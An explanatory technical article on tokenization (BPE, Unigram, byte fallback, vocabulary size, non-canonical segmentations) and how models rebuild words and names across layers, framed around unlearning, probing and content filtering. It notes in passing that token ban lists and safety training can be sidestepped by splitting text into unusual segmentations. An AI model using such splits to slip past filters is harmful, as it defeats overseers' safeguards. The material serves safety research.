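# How tokenizer design affects unlearning, probing and content filtering

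## How a tokenizer cuts text into tokens

A language model computes with numbers, so a tokenizer first converts text into a sequence of tokens, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word, or a few bytes. The tokenizer follows a fixed procedure and also converts the model's output back into text. Developers choose the vocabulary before they train the model, and the model learns everything it knows about language in terms of those tokens.

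Many safety techniques also work on tokens. In unlearning, researchers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge by changing how it predicts certain tokens. In probing, they look for warning signs in the vectors that the model computes at each token. In content filtering, they delete tokens from training data or ban them from the output. The text that each technique affects depends on where the tokenizer cuts. For example, the name of a drug can be a single token in one model and five tokens in another.

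### Byte-pair encoding

The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data-compression algorithm. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to translation systems, whose vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words had no entry for most rare words. According to *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026), virtually all current large language models use BPE.

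BPE starts with single characters as its vocabulary. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in a corpus, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. The sample code from Sennrich and colleagues does this on a corpus of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. (The code also appends an end-of-word marker, which the steps below leave out.)

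1. "e" and "s" are neighbours nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". "s" and "t" tie with them, and the code takes the pair it met first. The new symbol is "es".
2. "es" and "t" are now neighbours nine times, which gives "est".
3. The next highest count is seven, for "l" and "o" in "low" and "lower". (Again there is a tie, with "o" and "w".) This gives "lo".
4. "lo" and "w" also occur together seven times, which gives "low".

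The vocabulary now has 14 entries, one for each of the ten different letters in the corpus and one for each of the four merges. The number of merges is the algorithm's only setting.

To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest" is not in the corpus, but four merges reduce it to two tokens: l-o-w-e-s-t becomes l-o-w-es-t, then l-o-w-est, then lo-w-est and finally low-est. If the letters are numbered 0 to 9 and the merges 10 to 13, the model receives 13 and 11. "Wider" stays as five single letters because none of its pairs was frequent enough for a merge.

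The pieces in this example match a stem and a suffix only because of their frequency. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that Google's Gemma tokenizer cuts "tongueless" into "tong", "uel" and "ess". Tokenizers split rare words this way fairly often, and the names that safety researchers care about tend to be rare.

### Unigram and byte fallback

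Unigram, which *Subword Regularization* (2018) introduced, works in the opposite direction. It starts with a large set of candidate pieces, estimates a probability for each, and drops the pieces whose removal least reduces the likelihood of the corpus. The probability of a segmentation (a way of cutting a string into vocabulary tokens) is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so cutting "lowest" into "low" and "est" has probability p(low) × p(est). The tokenizer normally outputs the most probable segmentation, but it can also sample others because each has a probability.

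Both algorithms need a way to handle characters that were not in their training data. Byte-level BPE, which GPT-2 made standard, starts from the 256 possible byte values instead of from characters. UTF-8 encodes every character as one to four bytes, so the tokenizer can segment any string. Character-based tokenizers can do the same with byte fallback, which adds 256 byte tokens to the vocabulary for characters that have no token of their own.

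The share of text that ends up as loose bytes varies widely. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, an open-weight Chinese model, over text in 33 languages. Bytes from broken-up characters made up 0.003% of the tokens in Russian, 0.44% in Chinese web text, 1.3% in Korean and 45% in Amharic. These rates depend much more on the vocabulary than on the language. For Hebrew, the rate is 0.22% with Qwen3.8 and 44% with the smaller MiniCPM5-2B. When the rate is high, a single token often corresponds to no readable character. A few models use only bytes, which makes sequences about four times as long for Chinese and English, as measured in *One Byte, One Token* (2026).

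### What pre-tokenization forbids

Before BPE merges anything, a regular expression splits the text into chunks that roughly match words, numbers and punctuation marks. Merges cannot cross chunk boundaries. This step, called pre-tokenization, is meant to keep phrases like "the cat" from becoming single tokens, as Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) explain in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*. It also keeps "New York" from becoming one token, however often it occurs. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) mention this example in *TokSuite*, their study of 14 models that differ only in the tokenizer. Under an ordinary tokenizer, any name that contains a space is therefore a multi-token entity (a named thing whose name spans several tokens), even if the vocabulary is larger.

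The details of the pattern affect which tokens a text is cut into. GPT-2's pattern attaches a space to the word that follows, so "cat" at the start of a text and " cat" in the middle are different strings and can have different tokens. GPT-4 cuts "1337" into "133" and "7", whereas Qwen3.8 gives each digit its own token.

Regmi and colleagues found a more serious case in GPT-2's pattern, which defines a word as a run of Unicode letters. The Devanagari script writes most vowels as marks, which Unicode does not count as letters, so the pattern breaks a Nepali word at every vowel sign. Merges only join symbols inside a chunk, so a text can never have fewer tokens than chunks. The researchers trained two tokenizers that differed only in how they defined a word, and got 4.78 tokens per Nepali word with the old definition and 1.58 with the corrected one. When they raised the Nepali share of the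 training text from 5% to 95%, the old tokenizer's tokens per word changed by only 1.7%. Of the most-downloaded text-generation models on the Hugging Face hub, 63.3% use a letters-only pattern.

Most tokenizers in common use still forbid merges across spaces, but there are exceptions. *SuperBPE* (2025) first learns ordinary pieces of words and then allows merges across spaces, reducing the number of tokens by up to 33% at a vocabulary size of 200,000.

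### Vocabulary size

Developers choose the size of a model's vocabulary, and they have chosen larger vocabularies over the years. GPT-2's had 50,257 entries in 2019, according to *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026), a comparison of seven tokenizers. Several recent models have around 200,000 or more, but others have fewer. NVIDIA (2026) gives 160,000 for Kimi K3, and the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, lists a vocabulary for OLMo 3 that is about the size of GPT-2's.

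| Tokenizer | Vocabulary entries | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | Gubler |
| OLMo 3 | 50,280 | *Solar Open Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,815 | *Solar Open Technical Report* |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 130,560 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | about 160,000 | NVIDIA |
| gpt-oss | 200,019 | Gubler |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 200,061 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8 | 248,077 | Zhang and colleagues |
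| Gemma 3 | 262,145 | Gubler |

A larger vocabulary gives more of the rarer words their own token, so texts take fewer tokens. On one corpus of old Polish texts, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports 3.08 bytes per token with 4,000 entries and 4.21 with 32,000. But each prediction also becomes a choice among more options. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over V entries has a loss of log₂ V bits per token, a point that Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) use in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. That loss is 15.6 bits with GPT-2's vocabulary and 18.0 with Gemma 3's. The rarest entries in a larger vocabulary may also get very few training examples from the corpus.

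A larger vocabulary also takes more memory, because each entry needs its own vector. In Qwen3.8-27B, where each vector has 5,120 numbers, the table of input vectors alone holds about 1.27 billion parameters, nearly 5% of the model. This table makes up a smaller share of larger models. For A.X K1, SK Telecom started from a published formula that recommended about 132,500 entries, but chose 163,840 because it planned to train on a lot of data and because multiples of 128 suit the hardware (*A.X K1 Technical Report*, 2026).

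Vocabulary size is a poor guide to how finely a tokenizer will cut a particular text. Qwen2.5's tokenizer has 151,665 entries but uses 6.57 tokens per Nepali word, while the tokenizer that Regmi and colleagues built for Nepali and English has 65,536 entries and uses 1.69. When the vocabulary size is fixed, giving more entries to one language leaves fewer for the others. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) found that better compression for one language came at the expense of another. Fewer tokens also don't guarantee a better model. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a larger vocabulary cut Arabic from 1.37 to 1.10 tokens per word but did not reliably improve results on Arabic tasks.

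### Canonical and non-canonical segmentation

A vocabulary usually allows many segmentations of the same string, because any sequence of entries that joins up to form the string is valid. The canonical segmentation is the one the tokenizer produces, and all others are non-canonical. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of " cat", which is normally one token but can also be split into a space and "cat", or into a space, "c" and "at".

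A short recursion counts the possibilities. Let $W(i)$ be the number of ways to segment the part of the string that starts at position $i$. At the end of the string nothing is left to cut, which counts as one way. Elsewhere, add up $W(j)$ for every position $j$ at which a vocabulary entry starting at $i$ could end:

$$W(\text{end}) = 1, \qquad W(i) = \sum_{j\,:\; s[i:j] \,\in\, V} W(j)$$

Here $s[i:j]$ is the piece of the string between the two positions and $V$ is the vocabulary. For "lowest" and the 14-entry vocabulary from above, working from right to left:

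| Position | Rest of the string | Entries that can come next | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | (end) | | 1 |
| 5 | t | t | 1 |
| 4 | st | s | 1 |
| 3 | est | e, es, est | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| 2 | west | w | 3 |
| 1 | owest | o | 3 |
| 0 | lowest | l, lo, low | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |

There are nine segmentations, and "low" plus "est" is the canonical one. Zheng and colleagues use the same recursion to draw each segmentation with equal probability. At each position $i$, they pick the next cut $j$ with probability $W(j)/W(i)$.

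Real vocabularies have many more overlapping entries, so they allow far more segmentations. Under the Llama 2 tokenizer, the word "Tokens" has 52 segmentations, and the abstract of the paper by Geh and colleagues has more than 10²⁶⁷. Nobody could check that many one by one, but counting them is fast because the recursion visits each position only once.

### Fertility

Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer uses per word of a language. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, it published the same greeting in 20 languages with token counts for its old and new tokenizers (*Hello GPT‑4o* (2024)). The English and Hindi versions each have 17 words, counting by spaces. The new tokenizer uses 24 tokens for the English version, a fertility of 24 / 17 ≈ 1.41, and 31 tokens for the Hindi version, a fertility of 31 / 17 ≈ 1.82. With the old tokenizer, fertility was 27 / 17 ≈ 1.59 for English and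 90 / 17 ≈ 5.29 for Hindi.

A single short sentence full of punctuation somewhat overstates fertility, the number of tokens per word. Regmi and colleagues measured 1.23 tokens per English word for the GPT-4o tokenizer on a larger corpus. Fertility also depends on spaces between words, which Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not have. Gubler counts tokens per character in those scripts, and the results are not comparable with tokens per word. Fertility is an average, so it can be close to 1 for English while an unusual English surname still takes four or five tokens.

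### From tokens to hidden states

The model uses each token's number to look up a row in a table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector learned in training. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position with information from that position and the ones before it. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state at the last position to compute the probability that each vocabulary entry is the next token.

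A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states to detect a concept, such as whether a text is about explosives. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. It typically uses a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which the model must still perform well. A content filter removes or blocks text on an unwanted subject, and developers can apply one to training data, users' prompts or the model's output.

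### Token identity and token position

Some of these techniques depend on token identity, meaning that they act on particular vocabulary numbers. A list of banned tokens is the simplest example. With the toy vocabulary, a developer who wants to keep the word "low" out of the output could set the probability of entry 13 to zero at every step. But the model can still produce "low" as "lo" plus "w", or letter by letter. The ban also blocks the canonical segmentation of "lowest", which the developer did not intend.

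Other techniques label or read each token position using its context, regardless of which token is there. Examples include a probe that reads the hidden state at every position of a prompt, and the method in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), which averages hidden states over all positions of a text to find a direction that corresponds to the model's assistant character.

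Working at token positions avoids the ban list's problem, but the tokenizer still determines how many positions there are and how much of a word each one covers. The persona researchers worried that averaging over many small fragments might explain the differences they saw between languages. After they controlled for each language's share of web text, fertility had no significant link with the vector's length (p = 0.544), but a smaller link with its similarity to the English direction remained (p = 0.005).

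A technique can use both positions and vocabulary entries. For example, an unlearning method may use context to find the positions where a person's name occurs, then lower the probability of the exact entries that spell it there. If the name were "lowest", the canonical segmentation would give the method two positions and two entries, "low" and "est". The letter-by-letter segmentation has six positions, and neither entry appears at any of them.

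## How a model rebuilds words and names from their pieces

When a tokenizer cuts "lowest" into "low" and "est", the model starts with one vector for each piece, and neither vector represents the whole word. Real tokenizers often produce pieces that are less related to the word's meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer cuts into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east. Models still handle most such words well, so their layers must combine the pieces into a representation of the word, which researchers call detokenization. A probe for a concept can only succeed at a position and layer where the model has already combined the pieces.

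### What attention and feed-forward layers can do

Each layer has two parts, and both add their output to the hidden state:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $a$ comes from attention, which uses several parallel heads, each with its own weights, to copy information from earlier positions to the current one. The term $m$ comes from the feed-forward part, which transforms each position's vector independently of the others.

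So only attention can bring "low" and "est" together. Since it never copies from later positions, the vector at "low" contains nothing about "est", and the last piece of a word is the first position where the model has the whole word available. Names work the same way. At "Space", a model can't yet add facts about Seattle, because the text might continue with "Jam" instead of "Needle". (There are exceptions. After "The Eiff", the rest of the name is easy to guess.)

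### Tools for reading a hidden state

A hidden state in Llama 2 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers that people can't read directly. The logit lens compares it with the vectors in the model's vocabulary table and returns the closest entry. This is quick, but it can only return single tokens.

Patchscopes can return longer words. A researcher takes a hidden state from one run of the model and inserts it into a second prompt in place of a token, such as the X in "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". If the model then writes "unhappiness", the hidden state contained enough information to identify that word.

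These tools don't show which part of the model put the information there, so researchers find out by altering the computation. In activation patching, they copy one component's output from one run into a second run and measure how far the second run's result moves towards the first's. In a knockout, they set a component's output to zero, or block attention between two positions, and measure how much worse the model does.

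### One word through the layers

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages in how a model rebuilds a word, using the example of "unhappiness" split into "un", "h" and "appiness". In the first two or three layers, the position of "appiness" attends strongly to "un" and "h". Feed-forward layers then add a vector for the whole word to the hidden state at "appiness" until that vector dominates.

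The evidence for the first stage comes from 5,571 two-token words in Llama 2 7B. The second token's attention to the first peaked in the first 2–3 layers and then fell by up to 90%. Single-token words also attended to the token before them in the early layers, but much less.

The researchers ran three tests on the same 32-layer model to see how often the whole word appears at the last piece. They cut single-token words into two to five pieces ("cats" into "ca" and "ts"), introduced typos into single-token words, and used words that the tokenizer always splits. The logit lens works for the first two tests because the correct answer is a vocabulary entry. The third test needed Patchscopes, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others.

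| Words tested | Recovered at the best layers | Recovered at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, cut artificially | over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
| Single-token words with a typo | about 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
| Words that always take several tokens | 64% (layers 5–7) | 77.4% |

In most cases the word became readable after 3 to 5 layers, though some words took up to 15. The remaining 22.6% of multi-token words never became readable at any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words are missing from the model's "inner lexicon", the set of words it recognizes as units beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. The model might instead represent some of them in a form that this prompt doesn't reveal.

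To test whether the model recognises whole words or only registers which pieces often occur together, the researchers made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of 10,000 real words, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier using the last piece's hidden state distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13. Accuracy was only 61% at the second-to-last piece, even though that piece also occurs often with its neighbours, so the signal depends on the word being complete.

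Knockout experiments support the second stage. The researchers split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward updates that matched the full word, which came from about 5% of the layers. The model then recovered the full word 18% of the time, down from 85%, while removing the same number of random updates made little difference. Removing the matching updates also made the model's answers less accurate. When country names were split in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. This fell to 74% when the researchers removed random updates and to 41% when they removed the ones that matched the country's name.

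### What passes between the pieces

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process in more detail. They split words that are normally a single token into several tokens and compared the model's representation of each split word with that of the intact word. Their score, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two hidden states near the end of the network (layer 30 of 32 in Llama 2 7B). A score near 1 means that the model has rebuilt the word.

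Canonicity also tracks the model's predictions. The model's top next-token prediction after a split word matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time for the fifth of words with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth. Where a word is split can matter a lot. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" plus "vanced" works well, but after "advance" plus "d" the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word.

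The experiment compares pairs of split words that have one piece in common:

- "po" + "or" gives a good representation of "poor" (0.91), and "err" + "or" a bad one of "error" (0.48). The last piece is the same, so any difference at that position must have arrived through attention.
- "fo" + "lder" works (0.94), and "fo" + "od" doesn't (0.51). Here the first piece is the same, so attention brings nearly the same information to the last position in both words. The difference must come from how the model processes the last piece.

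In pairs like "poor" and "error", Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at the last piece from the successful word into the failed one. At layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero), this closed 53% of the gap between the two words. In pairs like "folder" and "food", it closed 1%, but copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention passes on a signal about the first piece, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last piece. The signal is largely specific to split words, since copying the attention output closed only 6.2% of the gap for ordinary phrases like "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

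The two papers partly disagree about what the feed-forward part does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a word from memory, though they call their lexicon "soft" and allow a word to be stored in several layers. When Busigin and Pinter gradually raised the feed-forward output at layer 1 from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. A lookup that either finds an entry or doesn't should have produced a jump. The smooth rise suggests that the inner lexicon isn't a list from which a developer could delete one entry without affecting the others.

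### More pieces need more layers

Words split into more tokens take more layers to rebuild, but the increase levels off. For two-token words, the hidden state after layer 2 was enough to close 80% of the gap. Three-token words needed about three more layers, and each further token added less than one, so six-token words reached 80% by layer 6.

The middle pieces help by relaying information about the first piece to later positions, within a window of two or three layers. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle positions at once, canonicity fell by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words.

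These layer numbers are lower than those in the table above because Busigin and Pinter looked for the layer at which the hidden state contains enough information for the rest of the network to finish the word. The logit lens can identify the word only once the hidden state closely resembles the word's own vector, which happens later.

The number of layers also varies between models, depending on how they encode positions, though the researchers found the same division of labour in all twelve models. Models with rotary encoding, which builds the distance between two tokens into attention, needed 1–5 layers for two-token words. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, needed 5–10. Model size and tokenizer didn't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that learned positions make it harder for an attention head to pick out the previous token, but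 they haven't tested this.

A linear probe on these early layers could predict whether the model would successfully rebuild a split word. In Llama 2 7B, its AUROC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5.) The task was easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers kept only the best and worst fifths of the words. They also had to leave out words and names that always take several tokens, since these have no single-token version to compare with. The method therefore can't test rare names, which are among the cases where detokenization matters most.

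### Evidence from the weights alone

All of these experiments depend on which words the researchers chose to run through a model. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) avoided this dependence by reading part of the process directly from the weights of the small, 12-layer version of GPT-2.

In the first layer, the input at each position is the token's embedding $e$ plus a vector $p$ for the position. The attention score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ therefore splits into separate terms. Leaving out scaling factors and two bias terms, it is:

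$$(e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^\top = e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top$$

$W$ is a matrix of learned weights that differs for each head. The first term depends only on the two tokens, so the researchers could compute it for every pair in the vocabulary without running the model on any text.

With "iens" as the current token, the two earlier tokens with the highest scores in head 7, out of 50,257, were " sap" and "Al", which make " sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top three were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". Over all tokens, this head's scores predicted which pairs are frequent in real text with an average AUROC of 0.88. The terms that depend on position mostly favour nearby tokens. Combined with the token-pair scores, they direct attention to nearby pieces that are likely to belong to the same word or name.

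This independently supports the first stage, but only for one layer of one small model. It also doesn't explain what prevents this kind of attention when the current token is already a complete word.

### One name through the layers

For a name, a model has to recover facts as well as the right string. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies how GPT-2 and GPT-J do this. One of its examples is the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name takes four tokens: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

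The attributes rate measures how closely a hidden state relates to its subject. It is the share of the hidden state's 50 top-ranked vocabulary tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject, not counting common words and word fragments. For "Joe Montana", the top-ranked tokens in GPT-J's later layers include "NFL", "quarterback" and "football".

A name's token embeddings carry little of this information before the first layer. Their average had an attributes rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. At the last piece of the name, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at the first piece or at the token after the name. Geva and colleagues call this subject enrichment. They knocked out parts of the network and found that early feed-forward layers were the main source of the added information.

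The facts stay at the name until the model uses them to make a prediction. The researchers tested this with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right answer is "Apple". They blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the name, a few layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35–45%, in earlier layers. So the model first processes the relation in the prompt (here, ownership), and then attention heads retrieve the matching fact from the name. The researchers saw this extraction in about 70% of predictions. Causal tracing, the method behind the fact-editing technique ROME, also located facts at the last piece of a name.

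Feed-forward layers may not do the enriching in every model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the analysis on 17 models. GPT and Llama models fit the earlier account, but in Qwen models the early attention layers contributed more than the feed-forward layers at the last piece of the name. However, one of the tests barely showed this effect. The researchers attributed this to the test itself and replaced it with a full knockout, which did show the effect. They also used only 100 facts for evaluation. The DeepSeek model in their main results showed the same pattern as Qwen, but it is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, so it adds little independent support.

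### What disappears at the last piece

The last piece gains information about the word but seems to lose information about the tokens that form it. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from a hidden state, the token at that position or a nearby one. The probes were reasonably accurate on most tokens. But at the last piece of a name or a multi-token word, accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for the earlier pieces and for the last piece itself. For example, within those layers, a probe at "Wars" became unable to identify the previous token as "Star". The first pieces of names didn't show this drop.

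If the hidden state represents the word as a unit, this finding doesn't conflict with the Patchscopes results, where the model could spell out a whole word from the same kind of hidden state. A linear probe would find no trace of the separate tokens, but the model could still turn the unit back into tokens, as it does whenever it writes a word.

The researchers used token erasure to look for other sequences that a model treats as units. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, they defined the score

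$$\psi = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i\in\{-2,-1\}} w(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big)$$

Here a probe at position $t$ gives some probability to the correct token $i$ places away, and $\delta(t,i)$ is how much that probability drops between layers 1 and 9. The weight $w$ is $+1$ if that token is inside the sequence and $-1$ if it is outside. For "Star Wars", the score rises if "Star" and "Wars" become harder to recover from the state at "Wars". It falls if the words before the name become harder to recover from the state at either token.

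The method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B in 500 Wikipedia articles, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. However, it found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in those articles. A high score is some evidence that a model treats a sequence as a unit. Because the method misses so many words, a low score is very weak evidence that the model doesn't.

### The last piece or the average

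Most of this research studies a name through the hidden state at its last piece. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether that state contains the whole name. They took hidden states from names in news text and trained a single vector that prompts the model to write out each name from its hidden state alone.

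The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly from the last piece, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences, so models treat names differently from arbitrary text. When the original sentence was also available, Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, got 93% of names right because it could copy them. A model therefore does not need to store the full spelling at the last piece while the earlier pieces are still in its context.

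Averaging over all of a name's positions worked better than using the last piece alone, most clearly before the first layer, where the average gave 51% and the last piece 33%. An average loses the order of the pieces, and the model sometimes turned "ITALY" into "YALIT". In the middle layers, the last piece's hidden state gave up to 64%, compared with 51% for the average of the raw embeddings, so it contains more than a mixture of the pieces.

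However, averaging the hidden states of a name's pieces worked less well for facts. A linear map trained to link landmarks to their countries, such as the Eiffel Tower to France, worked best on hidden states from the last piece. Token erasure plausibly explains this. The earlier positions still hold information about their own tokens, which helps with spelling. But they come before the end of the name, so they have less information about whom or what it refers to, and including them in the average dilutes the facts at the last piece.

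*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) used 164,516 sentences to test whether mentions of the same entity form a cluster. Averaging over a name's pieces gave nearly the same results as using only the last piece, except at layer 0. On ambiguous names such as "Georgia", which can mean a country or a US state, Llama 2 7B's score (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. On entities that go by several names, it rose from 0.29 to 0.82. The setup favoured the models, since each read the sentence twice and the researchers used the second mention.

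### Looking for a concept at one position

If a probe reads only one position, the last piece of the name is usually the best choice for facts about the entity, but only after the first few layers. Results can also get worse in later layers. In Sakata and colleagues' test with several names for one entity, the score for Llama 2 7B fell from 0.82 at layer 8 to 0.64 at the end of the network, perhaps because the later layers prepare to predict the next token.

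A probe that reads every position has a different problem, which affects how to pool its results. When a name is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea", only the last position has access to the full name. If a researcher labels all four positions as "about Pietro Mennea", three of the four training examples come from hidden states that the model computed before it had the whole name. The problem is worst for someone who searches for the first piece of a name, because that position has access to none of the later pieces.

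Reading a name's last piece also requires knowing where the name ends. *ToMMeR* (Morand, Tomeh and colleagues, 2025) showed that early hidden states contain this information. Its detector has 274,000 parameters and reads layer 6 of a small Llama model. For each possible span of text, it measures how strongly the tokens match each other and adds a score for the span's last token and for the token after it. Across 13 English benchmarks, it found 93% of the labelled names and concepts, and Morand and colleagues estimate that about 90% of its detections were correct. It worked almost as well on the output of the first layer, so the model marks out names before it has finished enriching them. On Chinese, however, it found only 41%, which the researchers attribute to differences in tokenization and syntax in a mostly English model.

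### Which names need rebuilding

The vocabulary determines which words and names a model has to rebuild from pieces. "France" is a single token in many models, so its embedding already stands for the whole name. "Mandelbrot" takes four tokens in an example from Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski. In their news data, 87% of names took at least two tokens with a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. Capitalization can also change the number of tokens, as in Llama 2, which splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

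A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary can keep more words as single tokens. Llama 3 has about 128,000 entries and Llama 2 has 32,000. When Feucht and colleagues ran their method on Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the sequences it found were multi-token words or names. Many were longer expressions, such as "gold medalists", or pieces of code. This is consistent with Llama 3 having fewer single words to rebuild, though the method misses too much for a firm comparison. Names with spaces take several tokens with either vocabulary.

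The names that still need rebuilding are mostly rare, and rare names are also the hardest for models to rebuild. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski found that whether a model could reproduce a name depended more on how often the name appeared in training data than on how many tokens it had. The name of an obscure drug or a private person is therefore likely to be split into several tokens and to have a weak representation at the last one.

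Developers can also change the vocabulary after training. Kaplan and colleagues turned the rebuilt hidden states of multi-token words into new vocabulary entries, training only two small correction matrices. On Arabic Wikipedia, Llama 2 7B then predicted the new entries correctly 40.2% of the time, almost as often as the original model had predicted the first pieces of the same words (41.3%). Across three datasets, texts became 10.5–14.5% shorter in tokens. When a word goes from four tokens to one in this way, a ban list or forgetting loss written for the old pieces no longer matches it.

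## Whether models treat two segmentations of the same text alike

Language models train almost exclusively on canonical segmentations. If a model treats other segmentations of the same text differently, a safety technique that works on canonical segmentations may fail on the others. Early layers can rebuild many, but not all, words from unusual pieces.

### Segmentation invariance

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, state the ideal as a condition on the model's output:

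$$f(t_1) \approx f(t_2) \quad \text{for all } t_1, t_2 \in \mathcal{T}(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is the set of all token sequences that spell the string $x$, and $f$ is the model's output, which can be a set of next-token probabilities, a hidden state or an answer to a question. With the toy vocabulary, "lowest" has nine such sequences, and a segmentation-invariant model would give nearly the same output for all of them.

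In practice, researchers usually compare the canonical segmentation with a random one, or with one that makes every character its own token. They run the same benchmark on both and report the relative drop in accuracy $A$:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{A_{\text{canonical}} - A_{\text{other}}}{A_{\text{canonical}}}$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the relative drop is 25%. A drop of zero doesn't prove that a model treats both segmentations alike, because it can get different questions right with each one and still have the same score.

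### Where unusual segmentations come from

Users normally can't choose a segmentation, but developers sometimes change the tokenizer after training. Some prune the vocabulary to save memory. If a developer removed "est" from the toy vocabulary, "lowest" would become "low", "es" and "t". Others switch to a tokenizer that suits a new language, which can also change the segmentation of text the model already handled well.

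Typing errors have a similar effect. In an example from Altıntaş and colleagues, GPT-4o's tokenizer has a single token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". This split is the canonical segmentation of "doctro", which is a different string, but the model still has to recover the word "doctor" from it.

A prompt can also end in the middle of a token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, give the example of a prompt ending in "natural language processin". The obvious next letter is "g", but a small Llama 3.2 model gives it a probability of only 0.002. In training, "processing" was always one token, so the token sequence "process", "in", "g" never occurred. The segmentation with the whole token is about 30 million times more probable than the one the prompt forces, although both spell the same text.

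English speakers can mostly avoid ending a prompt partway through a token by stopping after a complete word, with no trailing space. That doesn't work in Chinese, where 14–25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In code, six of the seven tokenizers that Xu and colleagues tested put at least half of all punctuation boundaries inside a longer token. The researchers asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them its beginning, cut off at one of these boundaries. Accuracy was 60–95% lower than when they moved the cut back to the edge of a token, and larger models did no better.

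Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck found in 2025 that safety training is also less effective on text segmented in unusual ways. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that this finding is limited to English.

### How much performance models keep in English

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks with the text segmented in unusual ways. Their random segmentations were always finer than the canonical one. The table shows the average share of its original score that each model kept.

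| Model | Random segmentation | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

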